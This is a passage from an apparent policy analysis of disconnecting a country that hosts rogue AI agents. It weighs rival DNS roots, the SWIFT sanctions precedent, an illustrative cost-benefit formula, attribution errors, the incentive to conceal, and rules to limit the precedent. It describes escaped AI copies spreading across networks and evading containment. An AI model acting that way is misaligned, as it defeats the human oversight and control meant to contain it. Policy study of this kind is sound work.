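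Nearly all these demands predate the exclusions of 2022. Governments had already split over the internet in 2012, when 89 of the 144 delegations at an ITU conference signed a revised telecommunications treaty and the others, including the United States and most of Europe, did not sign at the time. A cut-off would therefore strengthen an existing movement, though one that has so far consisted mostly of statements. Russia has gone further by building a national domain name system as a backup. Actual separation would mean running a different set of names from everyone else while the links abroad still worked. No country with a large online economy has tried this. North Korea comes closest, since most users there can reach only a closed domestic network.

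### Why a rival root is easy to build and costly to use

The root is a public file of about two megabytes, with entries for roughly 1,400 endings such as .com and .ru. To make its own, a government would copy the file, edit it, put it on its own servers and tell the country's internet providers to send their queries there. Providers keep a short list of root server addresses in their equipment, and replacing it is a minor change. If they check digital signatures on the entries, the government would also have to sign its version and give them its own key. A competent team could probably have a working system within weeks.

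An exact copy of ICANN's root file doesn't divide the internet. Names lead to the same places as before, and the government has a backup if it loses access to ICANN's version. Some operators already keep a local copy to make lookups faster. Problems start if the rival root adds an ending that ICANN's lacks, because nobody abroad can open the sites that use it, and email to those addresses bounces. If ICANN later gives the same ending to someone else, the same name leads to different sites depending on where the user is. Sites using the added ending would also struggle to get certificates that browsers accept, because the established authorities won't issue one for a name that doesn't exist in the shared root.

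Each of these drawbacks shrinks as more networks adopt the rival root, and the first country to use it faces nearly all of them. They arise because names can be unique worldwide only if everyone relies on one root, as the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers, explained in 2000. A group of countries that trade heavily with one another could bear the drawbacks more easily than one country could. But the group would also have to agree on who ran the root, and India and China might find that at least as hard as accepting ICANN.

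A rival address registry would also be useful abroad only if foreign networks accepted routes to its addresses. China and India already have national registries that distribute addresses within the regional system, so they have the staff and records to run a separate one. But if the old and new registries assigned the same block to different networks, most operators would probably follow the old one's records, because they would have more customers on that side.

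A national root or registry wouldn't protect a country against the most likely form of outside disconnection, in which carriers withdraw transit. A national root would keep domestic names working, but it couldn't restore foreign routes. A government that understood this would respond as Cambodia did and look for carriers in countries that were unlikely to join a coalition. It would have a practical reason to build a root or registry only if ICANN or a registry had taken part in the cut-off, as Ukraine asked them to in 2022. But a government that had wanted to replace ICANN for years might still use a carrier boycott as an argument for doing so.

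### The parallel with SWIFT

Banking is the best-measured comparison, because governments have repeatedly shut other countries' banks out of a shared network and central banks publish figures on the alternatives. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and deny others access (the "chokepoint effect").

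Farrell and Newman tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. In finance, the United States had both gathered information and shut others out. On the internet, it had gathered a great deal of information but had done much less to shut others out, which they attribute partly to American institutions and norms. If they are right, cutting a country off from outside would break with a restraint that other governments have been able to rely on.

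SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks in March 2012, after the European Union made it illegal to serve them. It readmitted many of them in 2016 under the nuclear agreement, and suspended some again in November 2018, after the United States had left the agreement. In Russia, as in Cambodia, a threat was enough to start work on a substitute. When British officials and others suggested excluding Russia from SWIFT over Crimea in 2014, its central bank began to build its own messaging system, SPFS. The EU removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022 and three more in June, including Sberbank.

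China's system, CIPS, opened in 2015 and does a different job, since it clears and settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages. Both systems have grown since 2022, by their central banks' figures:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPFS, foreign participants | 52 in 12 countries (April 2022) | 159 in 20 countries (January 2024) |
| CIPS, value of payments | 79.6 trillion yuan (2021) | 175.5 trillion yuan (2024) |
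| CIPS, number of payments | 3.3 million (2021) | 8.2 million (2024) |

Neither has come close to replacing SWIFT, which connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and carries more than 40 million messages a day. CIPS handled 8.2 million payments in all of 2024. One payment can need several messages, and many messages concern securities, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap. Many banks that use CIPS still send it their instructions through SWIFT.

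The exclusions did not cause all of this growth either. The value of payments through CIPS had already risen by about three-quarters in 2021, before the invasion, as China promoted the use of its currency. Exclusion played a larger part in the growth of SPFS. In January 2023 Iran and Russia announced that they had linked their banks' messaging systems. But outsiders could still put pressure on foreign banks that joined. In 2024 the EU forbade its banks operating outside Russia to connect to SPFS, and the US Treasury warned foreign banks that joining could expose them to sanctions.

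The comparison supports a moderate version of the fear of rival institutions. Two major powers built working alternatives and other countries' banks joined them, but the shared system remained dominant. That took about a decade, however, and a system can be valuable as a backup long before it carries much traffic.

The comparison with SWIFT applies less well to the internet. SWIFT is one organisation under Belgian law, so a single legal order can remove a bank. In that respect it is much more like ICANN than the carriers whose links a coalition would have to cut. A rival payment system is also useful when only two countries have joined, because they can settle their own trade through it and keep using SWIFT for everything else. A rival root with different contents has no such middle stage, because its users want to reach the same names as everyone else. The growth of SPFS and CIPS therefore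 probably overstates how fast governments would move to a separate system of names.

In another respect, the SWIFT precedent may understate the reaction. The EU left many Russian banks connected in 2022, and companies that needed to pay abroad could often use one of those. A complete cut-off of a haven state would leave everyone inside with no alternative, and it would stop nearly everything else along with payments. Other governments would therefore have more to guard against than they did in 2022. They might also doubt any promise to restore the links, having seen Iran's banks return to SWIFT and lose access again less than three years later.

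## Weighing the containment gained against the harm of the precedent

A cut-off could slow rogue agents this month and still do more harm than good if other governments spend the next decade preparing for their own. A simple inequality puts both effects on one scale. Disconnecting a haven state is worthwhile if

p × r × L > D + q × F

The left side is the expected harm that the cut-off prevents, and the right side is the expected harm that it causes. The values below are illustrative and in arbitrary units of harm.

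| Term | Meaning | Example value | The answer flips if it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that the threat is real | 0.1 | falls below 0.083 |
| r | Share of the loss that the cut-off averts | 0.3 | falls below 0.25 |
| L | Loss if the threat is real and nobody acts | 1,000 | falls below 833 |
| D | Direct harm of the cut-off | 5 | rises above 10 |
| q | Added chance of lasting fragmentation | 0.2 | rises above 0.25 |
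| F | Cost of that fragmentation | 100 | rises above 125 |

With these values, the cut-off prevents 30 units of harm and causes 25. If one person put r at 0.3 and another put it at 0.2, they would reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed about everything else, including how dangerous rogue AI is.

Some evidence about r comes from Russia, the scam compounds in Myanmar and the McColo shutdown, though none of it involves AI. D is probably the easiest term to measure, because governments have shut down their own networks hundreds of times. The evidence for q is indirect. Russian banks' certificates, Cambodia's rerouting and the alternatives to SWIFT show that threatened governments build or buy substitutes, but nobody can turn that into a probability. Nobody has estimated F, and its size would depend heavily on whether governments only kept a spare copy of the DNS root or separated their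 networks.

L is a guess, and a large enough guess decides the matter by itself. If L were a million, the formula would favor the cut-off even if the chance of a real threat were one in 12,000. Using it that way would mean disconnecting countries on almost no evidence. Officials could estimate p only once an emergency had begun. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, but suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than milder ones. That helps less with a haven state, because many copies of the AI would probably have left by the time the damage was obvious.

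The inequality also compares a cut-off with doing nothing, which is rarely the only alternative. Suppose a blocklist would avert 20% of the loss, with a direct harm of 1 and a q of 0.05. Its net benefit would be 14 units, compared with 5 for the cut-off. The cut-off would have to avert more than 39% of the loss to beat the blocklist, compared with 25% to break even against doing nothing.

### Blaming the wrong country

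A single p also combines the chance that rogue agents exist with the chance that outsiders have identified the right country. The agents may be running mostly somewhere else, with the accused country serving only as a relay. If the chance that they exist is 0.5, and the chance that outsiders have found the right country if they do exist is 0.2, then p is 0.1. Disconnecting the wrong country would contain almost nothing but would still set the precedent.

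In RAND's four exercises, held over two months from spring 2025, the players' response depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. Smith and colleagues gave each group of 11 to 14 players two hours and withheld the attacker's identity for the first half. Players who blamed China would have moved to pre-empt it elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait, which would have been hard to combine with seeking the Chinese help they would have needed against a rogue AI. If they blamed terrorists, they might have sought a broad international coalition, preferably including China.

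The players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Disconnecting a country would not be one of them. It would be retaliation if the country's own government had launched the attack, but if terrorists had launched it from there, the cut-off would make it harder for investigators to stay in contact with the local police.

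Not knowing whether more attacks were coming inclined the players towards aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. The pressure to cut off a country might therefore be strongest when officials know least about who is responsible.

These were discussions, not experiments, and about two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts rather than current or former officials. The exercises are useful for showing which facts a decision would depend on, but much less useful for predicting what a real government would do.

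In the example, governments can gain more by investigating first. Suppose a week's investigation would settle whether the threat was real, but the delay would reduce r from 0.3 to 0.2. Governments would then cut off the country only in the one case in ten where the threat was real, and the expected gain would be 17.5 units, compared with 5 from acting immediately. Waiting would still match acting immediately if the delay lost three-quarters of the containment. If officials are already fairly sure the threat is real, acting immediately is better. At a p of 0.9, it gains 245 units, while waiting gains 157.5.

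Few investigations would be that conclusive. The RAND players wanted a way to trace agents quickly to their origin or owner, and noted that the US government would need information from the operators of the affected networks. If those networks are in a haven state, their operators are abroad, and cutting the country off would make them harder to reach.

A false alarm would also make the precedent worse. If other governments saw that the threat had been real, q might be only 0.1, but after a mistake it might be 0.3. With a one-in-ten chance that the threat is real, q averages 0.28, which raises the expected harm to 33, more than the expected benefit of the cut-off.

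### Whether fear of a cut-off would lead governments to hide agents

The government of a haven state could often establish attribution sooner than anyone abroad, if it were willing. Research on disease outbreaks gives some idea of whether it would be willing, because governments that report an outbreak also risk isolation.

*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) argues that governments cannot credibly promise not to punish a country for reporting a disease outbreak. They all benefit when outbreaks come to light early, so they all have an interest in keeping that promise. But once an outbreak is public, some face pressure at home to close the border. A country that discovers an outbreak knows this and has a reason to keep quiet.

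Worsnop tested part of the argument on the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 8 August and advised against general bans on travel or trade. Of 194 countries, 44 imposed restrictions anyway. Only two did so before the declaration, and almost half did so within two weeks of it. The number of cases and deaths did not predict when countries acted. Worsnop concludes that the declaration probably provoked some of the restrictions, though a second wave came in October, after Ebola had spread to a nurse in Texas.

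This shows that governments have reason to fear isolation, but not that this fear leads them to hide outbreaks. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) addressed that question by examining how promptly governments reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, and found that both unwillingness and inability to report caused delays.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines meningitis reports from 54 African countries, where the incentives to report changed twice. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, at a price many could not afford. Governments may have feared that reporting cases would draw attention to their pilgrims. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidised vaccines to countries that reported an epidemic. Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting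 any cases fell by about 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rules and rose by about 6 points a year after the subsidies began.

The evidence that help encourages reporting is better than the evidence that penalties suppress it. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports as a comparison, the rise in reporting held up, while the fall shrank to 3.4 points and was only weakly significant. But WHO introduced a standard reporting method at about the same time as the vaccines, which may explain some of the rise, and the researchers caution that a study like this can't prove causation.

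The fall was steepest in countries that had rarely experienced large outbreaks, perhaps because they could more plausibly claim to have none. If governments behave the same way about rogue agents, a country with only a few copies would be the most tempted to hide them, even though early help could do the most good there.

South Africa's experience in November 2021 is more mixed. Scientists there and in Botswana identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus within a week of noticing a rise in cases, and their immediate warning gave other countries time to prepare, according to *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*. The Economist's *The Omicron variant and travel bans are hurting southern Africa* (2021) reported that Britain closed its airports to South African flights within hours of the disclosure. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, called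 the bans "akin to punishing South Africa" for its scientific skill in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), and complained that countries with cases that had no recent link to southern Africa were treated very differently. WHO officials warned that such bans could deter other countries from reporting variants, according to The Washington Times (2021).

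But South Africa did report Omicron. WHO's head of emergencies said at the time that border closures had followed earlier variants too, so South Africa's government can hardly have been surprised by them. Countries that know they risk isolation don't always hide a variant, at least where independent scientists would find it anyway. Britain's ban also had little lasting effect. Omicron was the dominant strain there by the time Britain lifted the ban on 15 December, according to the journal article *Omicron*.

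Governments sometimes report outbreaks late for reasons other than concealment. Field epidemiologists who took part in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described political obstacles, but also shortages of staff, money and diagnostic equipment. A government might similarly not know that rogue agents were running in its territory. Concealment could be more attractive with agents than with a disease, because an epidemic kills a country's own people, whereas agents that only used spare computing power and attacked targets abroad would give the host country much less reason to seek help. But foreign network operators would see some of the agents' traffic whatever the government said.

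The formula leaves out concealment, and even a small increase in concealment could decide the result. Suppose there is an even chance that another haven state emerges later, and that the first cut-off makes that state's government 10 percentage points less likely to report promptly. If a prompt report would avert 100 units of a 1,000-unit loss, the added expected loss is 5 units, which equals the entire margin in the example.

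A coalition could try to remove the advantage of silence by threatening to act on suspicion alone. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) analyses a version of this policy, "preemptive sanctions" that other countries impose because they fear an outbreak, before anyone confirms it. If silence no longer protected a government, it would have less to lose by reporting. But the policy would also cause more false alarms, and a government with nothing to report could not easily prove it. The meningitis study suggests that it would be better to offer engineers and clean replacement equipment to any country that reports.

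An actual cut-off could also silence other sources of information. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links internet access and a free press to faster outbreak reporting. Journalists and engineers inside an isolated country would find it much harder to tell outsiders where the agents were, or that they had gone.

### National gateways

Some fragmentation could make a later emergency easier to contain, a benefit the formula omits. Suppose a government sees a neighbour disconnected and responds by routing all its international traffic through a few gateways it controls. If rogue agents then spread in its territory, it could stop them at its border within minutes, without waiting for foreign carriers to agree. It could also choose which hospitals and payment systems stayed connected.

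Experts on AI emergencies want something similar. Vermeer thinks it is infeasible to physically disconnect the internet quickly unless its operators substantially rebuild it for that purpose, and Gruetzemacher recommends that countries prepare to divide up their own networks. Gateways would do both on a national scale, so some of what opponents of disconnection fear would also be preparation for an AI emergency.

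The benefit depends on a willing government. A government that wanted to shelter agents could use the same equipment to keep its domestic internet running while outsiders cut it off. Concentrating a country's foreign links would leave outsiders fewer links to cut, making the country easier to isolate but also harder to pressure. Containment only requires stopping the traffic, so the coalition wouldn't need that leverage until it wanted the government to admit inspectors and the government was in no hurry to reconnect.

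If a gateway followed Gruetzemacher's rule that a compromised breaker should disconnect by default, anyone who tampered with it could also take the country offline. A government that had a gateway to stop rogue agents at the border could also use it to stop protesters from sending videos abroad, as Iran's government did in 2026. Governments face protests much more often than they are likely to face rogue AI, so most would probably use the gateways mainly for censorship. A few gateways in countries with independent courts might reduce the total harm, but a worldwide rush to build them probably wouldn't.

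### Rules that could narrow the precedent

A coalition that kept the option of a cut-off could agree on limits beforehand. In the example, limits that reduce q are the most valuable. Halving q to 0.1 would reduce the total harm of the cut-off from 25 to 15 units, so the cut-off would need to avert only 15% of the loss. Humanitarian exemptions that halved the direct harm would reduce the total by 2.5 units. The exemptions would matter far more than that to people in the country, and other governments would notice how the coalition had treated them.

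The coalition could publish its criteria for a cutoff in advance. They might require proof that copies of the AI were leaving the country, that the government had refused help or had failed to contain the AI even with help, and that a blocklist had not worked. A ruler who later cited the precedent to shut down the internet during a protest would fail these tests. The criteria would do less to reassure a government that feared being the next target, because the coalition would still decide whether they were met.

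Publishing the evidence would help ease that fear. South Africa's scientists shared their findings on Omicron at once, and a coalition could likewise give traffic records and samples of the agents' software to laboratories in countries that had not joined it. But publishing all the evidence would alert the agents, as a public blocklist would. A panel of engineers from outside the coalition could instead examine the evidence in private, provided other governments trusted the panel.

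Time limits conflict with Gruetzemacher's rule that containment should last until the threat is gone. But in the example, if the direct harm is 5 units a month and the share of the loss averted doesn't grow, a cut-off lasting more than two months does more harm than good. A compromise would be an order that lapsed after 30 days, restoring the links, unless every member of the coalition voted to renew it on new evidence.

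Reconnection could also be gradual. Gruetzemacher suggests that computer systems restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis after an emergency. A coalition could do the same with a country, first reconnecting the networks that inspectors had cleared and limiting how much data those networks could send. The government would then regain some access each time a network was cleared, instead of first having to prove that no copy of the AI remained anywhere.

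### How such limits erode

Critics can reply that frightened governments often ignore limits of this kind, as they have with the international health rules. The regulations that WHO members adopted in 1951 limited the measures a country could take against travellers and goods. When cholera broke out in four Asian countries in 1965, 33 governments exceeded those limits. WHO's members revised the rules in 2005, partly to stop this, but 47 governments restricted trade or travel against its advice during the 2009 flu pandemic, and 44 did so over Ebola. *International border restrictions during COVID-19 as global health security theatre* reports that every country introduced some kind of border measure against COVID-19 in early 2020, and that the rules had expressly prohibited some of the restrictions governments imposed in earlier outbreaks.

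During the Ebola outbreak, 150 countries followed the rules and imposed no such restrictions. Worsnop argues that the others broke the rules because they faced almost no penalty. WHO could have named them publicly but did not. The older regulations let a country bring a formal complaint, but only Turkey ever did, in 1970, and the 2005 revision dropped the procedure. A coalition's limits would therefore need a penalty that somebody had a reason to enforce. Members could write the limits into their own law, so that if a carrier kept refusing a country's traffic after an order had lapsed, it would be breaking its contracts and its customers could sue.

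In the health cases, governments mostly erred by doing too much at the start, rather than by refusing to stop. Britain ended its Omicron travel ban in less than three weeks. But governments can reimpose measures they have lifted. Gambia ordered airlines to cancel flights from three Ebola-affected countries in April 2014, withdrew the order in May, and banned travellers from affected countries in September, after WHO's declaration.

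That declaration also suggests a risk in publishing criteria and evidence. WHO meant it to coordinate a measured response, but it seems to have set off a rush of excessive ones. Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022) examine the same concern in a study of COVID-19, *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*. If a coalition announced that a country met its criteria for disconnection, companies and governments that had never agreed to the coalition's limits might cut off far more than it had asked, and nothing would oblige them to reconnect when the order ended.

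A coalition that promised limits and then broke them might alarm other governments more than one that had never promised any. Suppose q is 0.2 without limits, 0.1 if the coalition sets limits and keeps them, and 0.3 if it sets limits and breaks them. If it is equally likely to keep or break them, the expected value of q is still 0.2, so setting limits would help only if the coalition was more likely than not to keep them during the emergency.
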